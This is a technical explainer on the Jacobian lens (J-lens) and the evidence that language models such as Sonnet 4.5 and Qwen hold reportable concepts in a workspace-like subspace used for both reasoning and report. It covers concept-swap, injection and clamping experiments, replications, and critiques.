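Step 2 includes effects on later positions because models often retrieve information before using it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" while processing "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago". The words that determine which fact is relevant come later. Because "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", a method that considers only the next word will tend to miss it. According to the review, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests, so most of the measured improvement comes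 from including later words.

Some positions influence this average far more than others. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small minority of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour, so what a model "could say" is often what it could say soon. Others involve a few unusual positions that affect much of the later text, or that much of the earlier text affects. When Yan and colleagues built the lens from only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the largest effects, it got better at finding the concepts a model was using, so the ordinary J-lens includes many positions that contribute mainly noise.

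### The tuned lens

The tuned lens also uses a separate matrix for each layer, but it learns that matrix to match the model's final prediction, which it does very well. For a question whose answer depends on the colour of Mars, the tuned lens on Sonnet 4.5 shows "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the model. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens misses the first two words, which a researcher needs to understand how the model reached its answer.

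Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a known concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these concepts better than the other two on all six sets, although it beat the logit lens only modestly on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, as one would expect if it measures something else.

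The invited review argues that the tuned lens skips ahead because it learns correlations. When a model is representing basketball, later layers often go on to compute related things, and the tuned lens learns to predict those as well. The J-lens leaves them out because a tiny change in the activation isn't enough to trigger the extra computation.

Learning from correlations can't fully explain why the tuned lens skips ahead, because the J-lens might capture correlations too. Yan and colleagues prove that if the activations at a layer followed a normal distribution, the averaged Jacobian would be exactly the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the model's future final-layer vectors. The J-lens would then also be a kind of correlation, but with a different target. Real activations depart from a normal distribution, so the Jacobian and the slope are not identical in practice. But the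 tuned lens probably skips ahead partly because it targets the next token.

### From J-lens vectors to the J-space

The J-lens vectors are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, one for each token at each layer. A token's score depends on how well the activation lines up with its vector. In the worked example, the vector for "spider" is (−3, 3) and the vector for "eight" is (0, 1).

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that fit in a single token. When a model is thinking of a prompt injection (a hidden instruction meant to hijack it), the J-lens may show "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries, which the reader has to combine. For longer words, it may show only the first piece. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a description of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model needed the concept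 of a black hole to answer "event horizon", but the J-lens showed only "black", in eighth place, and that word alone doesn't distinguish a black hole from other concepts that start with "black", such as black coffee.

Researchers have two partial remedies for the difficulty of reading multi-token concepts. Gurnee and colleagues made vectors for whole words by averaging a model's activations at the end of passages that lead up to each word. Using these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven inside the model changed its answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". However, they had to choose the words in advance. Gong and colleagues avoid this by having the model complete the fragments that the J-lens finds, then checking each completed phrase against the original activation. Their method still misses most multi-token concepts, but across five models it put the right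 phrase in the top ten for 36.6 per cent of prompts on average, compared with 21.7 per cent for the whole-word vectors.

J-lens vectors also can't divide an activation into reportable and unreportable parts without further restrictions. A model has many more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can usually reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few vectors at a time, typically no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of all activations that can be built this way.

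In symbols, an activation $x$ is in the J-space if

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors, $S$ is the set of tokens used and $k$ is the limit on their number. Most activations are not in the J-space, but each has a nearest point there, which is called its J-space component. The difference between the two is the remainder.

With only one vector, the closest match to the activation (−2, 1) from the worked example is half of the "spider" vector, (−1.5, 1.5), which leaves a remainder of (−0.5, −0.5). This match is the J-space component, and it accounts for 90 per cent of the activation's squared length. In real models the proportions are roughly reversed, with most of the activation in the remainder.

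The J-space describes an activation as a list of concepts with amounts, so it leaves out how the concepts are related. For example, it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without recording that the spider has the eight legs. This matters for learned tendencies, which usually connect a situation with a response. A list containing "user", "wrong" and "agree" could come from a model that agrees with users who are wrong, or from one that is representing a user wrongly agreeing with somebody else.

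### Three bands of layers

The J-lens produces a list of words at every layer, but the kind of list varies between layers. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth, from 0 to 100, and divide Sonnet 4.5 into three bands.

| Depth | What the J-lens shows |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 38 | Mostly noise |
| About 38 to 92 (the workspace layers) | Abstract concepts that often persist over several words of text |
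| About 92 to 100 | The token the model is about to output |

When asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", the model simply counted. In the workspace layers, the J-lens showed words about introspection, such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which tracked the model's progress. In the last few layers, it showed the next token instead.

Several measurements change at about the same two depths. At around 38, the scores begin to concentrate on a few words, and the top-scoring word begins to stay the same from one position to the next. At around 92, the J-lens suddenly becomes much better at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues chose the boundary at 92 by judgement after looking at these statistics. They have no independent definition of what makes a representation part of the workspace rather than preparation for output, and they sometimes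 also find next-token predictions in the middle band.

The early layers may look noisy because the model hasn't formed any reportable concepts yet, or because it has formed some that the J-lens can't read. The second explanation is at least partly right. Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that the lens's approximations are less accurate in layers further from the output. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) also describes a modified lens, by Blank and colleagues, that finds some concepts at earlier layers than the J-lens does. When Gong and colleagues used that lens as the starting point for their own method, the method's success rate rose from 36.6 to 54.5 per cent. Where the workspace layers appear to start therefore depends partly on the lens, and finding no words in earlier layers is weak evidence that the model has nothing to report there.

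Even in the workspace layers, some lists make no sense to human readers. They could be noise, concepts with no single-token name, or real content that nobody has recognised. Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how common these lists are. People can also read too much into a list, because one that contains "spider" looks convincing to someone who already knows the answer. To find out whether the model uses these representations when it reports something, researchers have to change them and see whether the report changes.

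### Changing what the model says it thought of

In the first test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. They applied the J-lens just before the model answered. In the example they give, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens, and the model answered "Soccer". Across the 14 categories they used, words that ranked higher in the J-lens also tended to rank higher among the model's possible answers.

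This could be only a correlation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. If the J-space worked this way, changing it would not change the model's answer.

The researchers therefore swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside the model. If $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the two words, the swap is

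$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which is used to calculate $c$, the amount of each vector in the activation. $\sigma$ exchanges these two amounts, and the part of the activation that the two vectors can't describe stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby". To make the test demanding, the researchers used replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers before the swap. When they swapped J-lens vectors, the replacement reached the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

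Some success was likely, since the J-lens selects vectors for their effects on words. But it averages those effects over texts unrelated to thinking of a sport. The swap shows that the same vectors also control the answer in this situation, and that the answer was not already determined in a part of the computation the swap couldn't affect.

### Reporting an injected thought

People can report things they are not about to mention. To test whether a model can do something similar, Gurnee and colleagues adapted a protocol that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic developed in 2025. A researcher tells the model that they can insert "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials. They then ask whether it detects a thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The researcher knows what they inserted, so they can check the report against a fact about the model's internal state.

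In the adapted version, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to fill in what the thought was about. With nothing injected, its most likely answer was "elephant". That word also ranked highly in the J-lens while the model was processing the question, which suggested that the model was drawing its answer from the J-space at that earlier point.

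The researchers then added a single J-lens vector to the activations throughout the question. When they added the vector for "lightning", the model reported a thought about lightning. They tried 100 concepts, and the model named the injected one in most trials.

The researchers checked whether adding a vector for "lightning" simply made the model more likely to output that word everywhere. The vector had a strong effect at the position where the model had to name its thought, but they found no comparable effect at other positions in the reply. The concept was therefore available for a report without being forced into the rest of the text, which is close to what "reportable" means.

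This experiment provides much less evidence about whether the model can detect an injection, because the prewritten reply already claimed that there was one, and the model named an elephant even when nothing had been injected. In Dehaene, Lau and Kouider's terms, the result is evidence of C1, the availability of information for report, but not of C2, self-monitoring.

### Splitting a concept in two

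Changing a J-lens vector changes a model's reports, but changing other representations of the same concept might change them just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found a model's representation of a concept without using the J-lens, then split it.

The researchers asked the model to "Tell me about" a concept and recorded the activation just before it replied. They subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts to get a vector for what was distinctive about that concept. They then found the combination of up to 16 J-lens vectors that best matched it. This combination, the J-space component, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

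Next they repeated the test in which the model thinks of an item and names it, this time swapping one part of the concept vectors at a time. They scaled every change to the same size.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the replacement reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |
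| Remainders, with the J-space clamped | 0% |

The remainder contains most of what distinguishes one concept from another in the model's activations, but swapping it hardly ever changed the report. In the injection experiment, the J-space component led to a correct report almost as often as the J-lens vector, while the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

The last row of the table comes from a control that tests why swapping the remainders succeeded in 5 per cent of trials, as shown in the row above. The remainder might influence the model's reports without going through the J-space, or later layers might have detected the concept in the remainder and written it into the J-space, from which it was reported in the usual way. The researchers first ran the model normally and recorded how strongly the relevant J-lens vectors were present at every layer and position. They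 then swapped the remainders while holding those values fixed, or "clamped", so that the new concept could not enter the J-space.

Clamping eliminated the effect in the swap experiment and almost eliminated it in the injection experiment. If the remainder had its own route to speech, clamping would have made no difference. Global workspace theory's claim about reportability assumes that there is no general route to speech except through the workspace, and clamping directly tests that assumption for these concepts.

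To get the figures of 59 and 5 per cent, the researchers scaled both parts to the same size. This enlarged the J-space component far more than the remainder, because a component with 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance has only about a quarter of its length. The figures therefore show how much each part affects reports for its size, not how much a J-space component contributes at its natural strength. The method also favours the J-space component, since it defines the remainder as what is left after removing the vectors most closely tied to words. The clamp is better evidence because neither problem can explain its result. The remainder was close to its natural size or larger, and it still had no effect on the answer without the J-space.

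These are also easy cases for a method based on single words, because the reports were one-word names of things like sports and animals, and the researchers chose the concepts. The model never had to describe its own behaviour. The experiments also tested only reporting, which is just one of the abilities a workspace should support. Representations used only for reporting would have produced the same results, so the comparison with a global workspace depends on whether the model uses the same representations for anything else.

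## Whether reportable representations serve many processes

If the J-space is a workspace, its vectors should affect what a model does even when it isn't reporting anything. Gurnee and colleagues first asked Sonnet 4.5 to hold something in mind while doing an unrelated task.

### Holding a concept in mind

The model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. The researchers applied the J-lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked highly too. Other layers showed "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". As usual, the last few layers showed the next token, "edly".

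In a harder version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, and finally "seven". The model's output contained none of these words. In another task, the model silently counted the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the J-lens showed "forty", along with nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43.

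Gurnee and colleagues repeated these tasks many times on models of different sizes. Without an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared in the J-lens. With an instruction to think about it, the concept appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, and generally more often in larger models. With an instruction to ignore it, the concept appeared much less often than with an instruction to think about it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned. People show a similar "white bear" effect, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more frequent.

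"Don't think about X" suppressed X less than "ignore X" did, and just mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Much of the citrus result could therefore come from the mention of citrus fruits. The arithmetic result is better evidence of control, because the prompt never mentioned nine or seven and the model had to calculate them.

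A question can also change what enters the J-space. In one test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and the J-lens showed nothing about adjectives. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test that contrasts control with habit. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for France from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Removing the vector from the late workspace layers made "France" less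 likely under both instructions. The early vector therefore helped the model avoid saying "France", even though the J-lens selects vectors because they tend to make the model say a word.

The J-lens may be particularly good at detecting concepts that a model holds in mind. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that averaging over later positions favours representations whose effects stay steady from one token to the next. A concept held throughout a sentence has steady effects, while grammatical information often changes with every word. This helps explain why the J-lens finds "orange", but not how an instruction put it there. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the invited review, was surprised that the instructions worked and had no good explanation for how.

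### Reasoning with unspoken concepts

A model may hold a concept in mind without using it. To test for use, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts that it could complete only by working out something unstated. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

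Some later part of the model used the new animal, the ant, to retrieve its number of legs. A vector that only made the model say "ant" would have produced an animal's name instead of a number. So the same kind of vector that controls a report about a sport also supplies an input to a calculation.

J-lens vectors also influence plans. The model was completing a rhyming couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model wrote a line ending in "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the model was using the planned ending to choose the words leading up to it.

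Another prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and described the latest outcome as having made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, even though both versions mentioned both strategies. Swapping these representations reversed the choice in both directions. Nanda found this example especially convincing because there is no obvious reason for a strategy to be represented at the full stop ending a user's message unless the model is going to use it.

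The researchers also asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". This is weaker evidence of an intermediate step because, as Nanda points out, words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar vectors, so the swap may have changed the Chinese answer directly.

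In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-hop questions, which are factual questions with one unspoken intermediate step. They replaced the concept at that step with a random one from the same category, and counted a success only if the model's most likely output became the answer that fit the replacement. The swap succeeded on 54 per cent of trials for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model, and on 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

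Some questions need more than one unspoken step. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed the intermediate results in the order the calculation requires. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 were all absent for roughly the first third of the model and then rose together. 21 reached the top of the list about 71 per cent of the way through the model, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, came top only in the final layers. The researchers found that changing the activations at these depths changed the calculation. They also found the same order when they represented the numbers with average differences between activations, so the J-lens didn't create it.

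### Checking for a smuggled-in answer

The spider swap may have a less interesting explanation. Spiders and the number eight often go together, so the vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of the one for "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then insert the new answer directly, without any later process looking up the number of legs.

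Nanda describes a version of this problem in which a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris directly, without identifying France as a separate step. The vectors for France and Paris would both contain Frenchness, so swapping either would change the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues tested these explanations by swapping either the intermediate concept (the animal) or the answer (the number) at different ranges of layers. If the animal swap worked by inserting part of the answer, both swaps should start to work at about the same depth. If the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number, the animal swap should start to work earlier and stop working once the model has finished using the animal.

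The swap of intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than the swap of answers. So over part of the model, changing the intermediate concept was more effective than changing the answer, which neither of the simpler explanations predicts. This comparison used successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, so it indicates how the swap usually works when it succeeds. On some questions, the swap of intermediate concepts could still have introduced the answer directly.

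The researchers also tested whether the J-space is special for reasoning, as they had for reports. For each intermediate concept, they collected prompts containing different clues that implied the concept and different questions about it. They made a concept vector from the average activation for these prompts and split it as in the report experiments. The J-space component, now built from up to 25 J-lens vectors, typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

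Across 90 two-hop prompts, swapping the J-space components changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainders succeeded on 28 per cent of trials, but on only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space at its original values.

The remainder therefore mattered more for reasoning than for reports, where swapping it worked only 5 per cent of the time. As with reports, the clamp suggests that most of this effect passes through the J-space. But a component made of 25 vectors may include words related to the answer, such as "Beijing" in the component for China, and clamping those words could directly keep the answer from changing. The researchers reduced this risk by averaging over prompts that asked different questions, but clamping "China" alone would be a cleaner test.

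### One representation, many questions

A representation can contribute to reasoning even if only one process uses it. For example, a model might use one representation of France to find its capital and others to find its language and continent. Broadcasting requires these processes to be able to use the same representation.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that ask different things about the same item, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". They then swapped "France" for "China" in the same way for every prompt. The model answered with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. The researchers had put in only China, so the processes that used it produced the different answers.

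The full test covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four items and four questions. Four items allow 12 swaps, counting both directions, so the 16 questions gave 192 trials. The answer changed as intended in 76 trials, or 40 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap, so that it removed twice as much of the old concept and added twice as much of the new one, raised this to 101 trials.

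That improvement suggests that some of the original swaps were too weak. But almost half of the trials failed even at double strength, so the test is far from showing that every process reads from the J-space. The total of 76 successes also counts each question separately, so we can't tell from it how often a single swap changed the answers to several questions about the same item, which would be the best evidence for broadcasting.

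Swaps failed most often when the J-space contained little of the original concept, as measured by the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector. This similarity is high when the two point in nearly the same direction. Countries had the highest similarity and the most successful swaps, while number words had the lowest similarity and their swaps worked poorly. If an activation contains little of either vector, swapping them changes almost nothing.

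Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may use a workspace representation of numbers that doesn't match the J-lens vectors for words like "four". The earlier results count somewhat against a complete mismatch, since "nine" and "seven" appeared in the J-lens while the model was calculating 3² − 2. However, the model may represent numbers it calculates and numbers it reads in the prompt differently.

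### Connections to the rest of the model

If many processes use J-space content, the model's weights should show it. Gurnee and colleagues looked first at the MLP blocks. They fed single vectors into the MLP block of the next layer and compared the size of its output with the typical output for a random vector:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert m_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\text{median over random } r \text{ of } \lVert m_{\ell+1}(r)\rVert}$$

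Here $m_{\ell+1}$ is the MLP block in the next layer, and all the input vectors have the same length. A gain of 1 means the block responds to $v$ no more strongly than to a random vector.

The gain for J-lens vectors was about 1 before the workspace layers, rose to roughly 10 within them and fell again near the output. For vectors written by individual MLP neurons, it stayed close to 1 throughout. These measurements only approximate what happens in use, because a real activation contains many things at once and an MLP block may respond differently to the combination. A large gain also shows only that one block responds strongly to a vector, not that many separate processes do. In a separate analysis of individual neurons, the researchers found that J-space vectors connect to more neurons than other vectors do.

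They also measured the gain for features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into simpler parts. The features closest to the J-space had the highest gain, while the half furthest from it had barely more than the random level. In the early workspace layers, the closest features had even higher gain than the J-lens vectors. This suggests that the J-lens only approximates what the model broadcasts, perhaps because many of the model's concepts don't correspond to single tokens.

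The researchers then scored each attention head in the workspace layers on how strongly it transmits J-lens vectors and whether each vector is still recognisable afterwards. A head that turned "spider" into something closer to "ant" would score badly on the second measure. They called the top 1 per cent of heads on the combined score "broadcast heads".

Any set of vectors has some heads that transmit it best, so the researchers repeated the search with other sets. One was a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which keeps their lengths and the angles between them but changes their directions in the residual stream. The best heads for the J-lens vectors did better on both measures than the best heads for the rotated copy, the MLP neurons, or autoencoder features with weaker ties to the J-space.

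In the injection experiment, removing the broadcast heads lowered the rate at which the model named the injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. The injected concept was in the user's message and the report was in the reply, so information about the concept had to move from one to the other, and the broadcast heads seem to carry much of it.

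Removing these heads disturbed the J-space more than it disturbed ordinary text prediction. At the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the J-lens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent when the researchers removed random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. These figures show that reporting depends on the broadcast heads. Whether two-hop reasoning also depends on them is a separate question, and it matters because a relay that served only reports would hardly count as a broadcast system.

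### Selected for influence

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) raise an objection in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, another commentary that Anthropic invited. The J-lens selects vectors for their effects on a model's output, so it is unsurprising that they are influential. It might be collecting vectors that have large effects for unrelated reasons. One could matter to arithmetic and another to creative writing, without any shared mechanism that makes both available to the rest of the model.

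Ostrow and colleagues make the selection effect more precise. For a direction $v$ in the residual stream, the size of its effect under the averaged Jacobian $J$ is

$$\lVert Jv\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

where $a$ is the average size of its effect on a later position in a single text. The two $\rho$ terms range from 0 to 1, and measure how consistent the effect is across positions and across texts. Suppose one direction has an effect of size 5 that is always the same, so that both $\rho$ terms are 1. Another has an effect of size 12, but both of its $\rho$ terms are 0.5. The first scores 5 and the second scores 12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3. The J-lens therefore favours the first direction, even though the second usually has a larger effect.

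Ostrow and colleagues confirmed that the J-lens ranks information in this way in a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences. They tested only toy models and take no position on whether the J-space is a global workspace. Their result strengthens the selection objection by showing that the J-lens has built-in biases. It also weakens the objection, because one of those biases is toward representations that have a consistent effect in different contexts, and a representation that many processes share would need something like that consistency.

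The objection applies most strongly to the MLP gain measurements. Vectors with large effects on the output should often have large effects on the next layer too, and the comparison vectors weren't selected for influence. The autoencoder features come from a different method, but ranking them by their closeness to the J-space reintroduces the selection. A better comparison would use vectors that affect the output just as much but don't correspond to words.

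Butlin, Shiller and colleagues also doubt that the broadcast heads show a single shared mechanism. The scores are averages over many vectors, so a head could score high by relaying some parts of the J-space well and ignoring others, or by transmitting all of it imperfectly. They would find the case more convincing if individual heads relayed more of the J-space more accurately.

The objection explains the content of the model's answers less well. Selection for influence predicts that swapping France for China will have a large effect, but not that the model will give the Chinese capital to one question and the Chinese language to another. The J-lens selected the vector for its tendency to make the model say "China" across unrelated texts, not for its effect on any one question. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues agree that nobody could have predicted these results from the definition of the J-lens.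 They consider the findings strong evidence for a set of representations with special access to reasoning and report, though they are less sure that the representations form a unified system.

Later experiments included controls that bear on this objection. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) removed the J-lens vector for the concept a question was about, and the open model Qwen3.6-27B kept 72 per cent of its correct answers. It kept all of them when they removed the vector for an unrelated word. Both vectors came from the J-lens, so a vector doesn't matter to every question just because the J-lens selected it. But an unrelated word is usually almost absent from the activation, so removing its vector changes very little.

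*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) includes a control for this problem. The study tested Minerva-7B, an open model, on prompts that presuppose something false. Interventions along the target J-lens direction led to 11 corrections, while interventions using a random direction, an unrelated word or the word for the true answer led to none. The true-answer intervention disturbed the output as much as the successful one, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference. Eleven cases are few, and the automatic judging of this step was unreliable, but the result suggests that the content of the intervention matters.

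### Replications on open models

Nanda's team, which included Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had an advance copy of the Anthropic study and repeated parts of it on Qwen3.6-27B. They built the J-lens from only 25 short texts. Swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on the model's reports, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The team also reproduced the results for translation and recognising misspelled words.

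The two-hop results were less convincing. Swapping the intermediate concept did change the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better, as would be expected if the intermediate swap were also introducing the answer directly. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed altogether, which Nanda attributes to either mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. The review's main conclusion was still that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an imperfect view of it.

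The team also found that when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence". For example, Qwen normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but when the team pushed the activations away from these tokens, it started to praise the nutritional value of eggs. The tokens may therefore represent a decision to work out what kind of text the model is reading. The team calls the finding preliminary, because removing the tokens had little effect and pushing hard against them might disrupt the model in other ways.

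Wang and Reid carried out a broader replication, with eleven groups of experiments on the same Qwen model and on two small "looped" transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Ouro has 2.6 billion weights and runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn has 3.5 billion weights and, in these tests, ran a core of four layers 16 times.

| Test | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro | Huginn |
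|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped-in concept reaches the top five reports | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Model reports an injected concept | Most trials | None | 31% | None |
| Swap redirects a two-hop answer | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One concept swapped across many questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

The many-question test replicated best, with almost the same success rate on Qwen as on Claude. Qwen's two-hop result is also better than it looks, because the model answered only 63 per cent of those questions correctly before any intervention. Huginn answered just 28 per cent correctly, so its low score may mostly reflect that it couldn't do the task. Qwen's 52 per cent success rate is compatible with Nanda's result, since swapping the intermediate concept can often work and still be less effective than swapping the answer. But some of those swaps may have worked because the swapped representation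 also contained the answer, and the success rate can't rule this out.

Instructions also had an effect in Qwen. The target concept appeared at a rate of 0.38 when Wang and Reid told the model to focus on it, compared with 0.07 in the control condition. The rate was also 0.07 when they told the model to suppress the concept, so there was no white bear effect in this experiment. In a different test, they asked the models to think of a concept that the prompt hadn't named, and that concept became no more visible in the J-lens than comparable concepts.

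Wang and Reid attribute that failure to the J-lens, which they argue can't detect content that isn't influencing the next token. This explanation is doubtful because the J-lens uses an average calculated from other texts, so a concept doesn't have to affect the output for the current text to be detected. The citrus experiment depended on the J-lens finding a concept that had nothing to do with the next token. The models may instead not have activated the concept.

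The injection results fit least well with the idea that the same representations serve both reasoning and report. Qwen could reason with a swapped-in concept, but it never reported an injected one. Huginn almost always reported a concept that had replaced one it was about to name, but it reported none of the 97 injected concepts. Wang and Reid suggest that reporting new content depends on training a model to produce readable output at the end of every loop, as Ouro's developers did. They tested only one model of each kind, so they can't separate the effect of this training from that of other training differences. It seems clear that a model can have representations that several processes use without being able to report every concept that someone adds to them.

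Whether a process can use a representation also depends on the representation's location. *MicroLens* (2026) examined how Gemma 3 4B completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the word "Dallas", the J-lens showed "Texas" from about layer 7, and swapping it for "California" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. "Texas" was also the top word at the end of the prompt in layer 25, but the same swap there made the model name a state instead of a capital. The concept was just as readable there, but the process that looks up capitals no longer used it. This fits the architecture's limits on what information each component can access.

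*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports similar effects in models that take images as well as text. In its tests, the input identified one concept, which led to a second and then to the answer. Replacing the first concept inside the model could redirect the answer, and replacing both did so more reliably.

Nearly all these successes involve replacing one thing with another. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space also carries the roles that things play, such as who helped and who was helped in a sentence. Intervening there did not change how the models assigned roles, but in two of the three models, interventions along the same directions slightly changed what the models said about roles. The representations that affected what the models said about roles were therefore not the ones they used to assign them.

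## Information a model uses but does not report

Global workspace theory places most processing outside the workspace, so it predicts splits like the one between assigning roles and talking about them. If the J-space is a language model's workspace, the model should be able to do some tasks without using it.

There are at least three ways a model could use information that it does not report. The information may be absent from the J-space. It may be present there while the task relies on a separate representation of it. Or it may enter the J-space only when the model is asked a question that requires it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes examples of all three, mostly from experiments in which Sonnet 4.5 used the same information for different tasks.

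### The language of a passage

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers then swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language at every token of the question. For example, they swapped the Spanish vector with the French one when the passage was in Spanish.

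| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

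The researchers used eight passages. The model's answers to the first four questions changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while its output on the last two tasks hardly changed. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every kind of task, so it was in the J-space while the model continued the passage. The model didn't need it there to write Spanish, though someone reading the J-lens could easily have assumed that it did.

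The swap covered only the question, so the activations for the passage still represented Spanish, and attention heads could have read them while the model wrote its continuation. The experiment therefore shows only that the continuation didn't depend on the language label in the question, not that it didn't depend on the J-space at all. The contrast between tasks is still informative, because the model could also have attended to the passage when naming the language, yet it answered "French".

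### The length of a line

A second experiment avoids this problem because the swap covered every position. The model read a passage broken into lines of similar length. To continue it with line breaks in the right places, the model had to track how many characters fit on a line. The researchers compared this task with two questions about the count. The swap replaced any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

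| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text with line breaks | None | Breaks at about the right column | No change |
| Give the number of characters | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

An exact replacement would have changed 46 to 66. The answer of 65 may mean the model represents the count only approximately, which would fit the J-lens often showing several neighbouring numbers at once.

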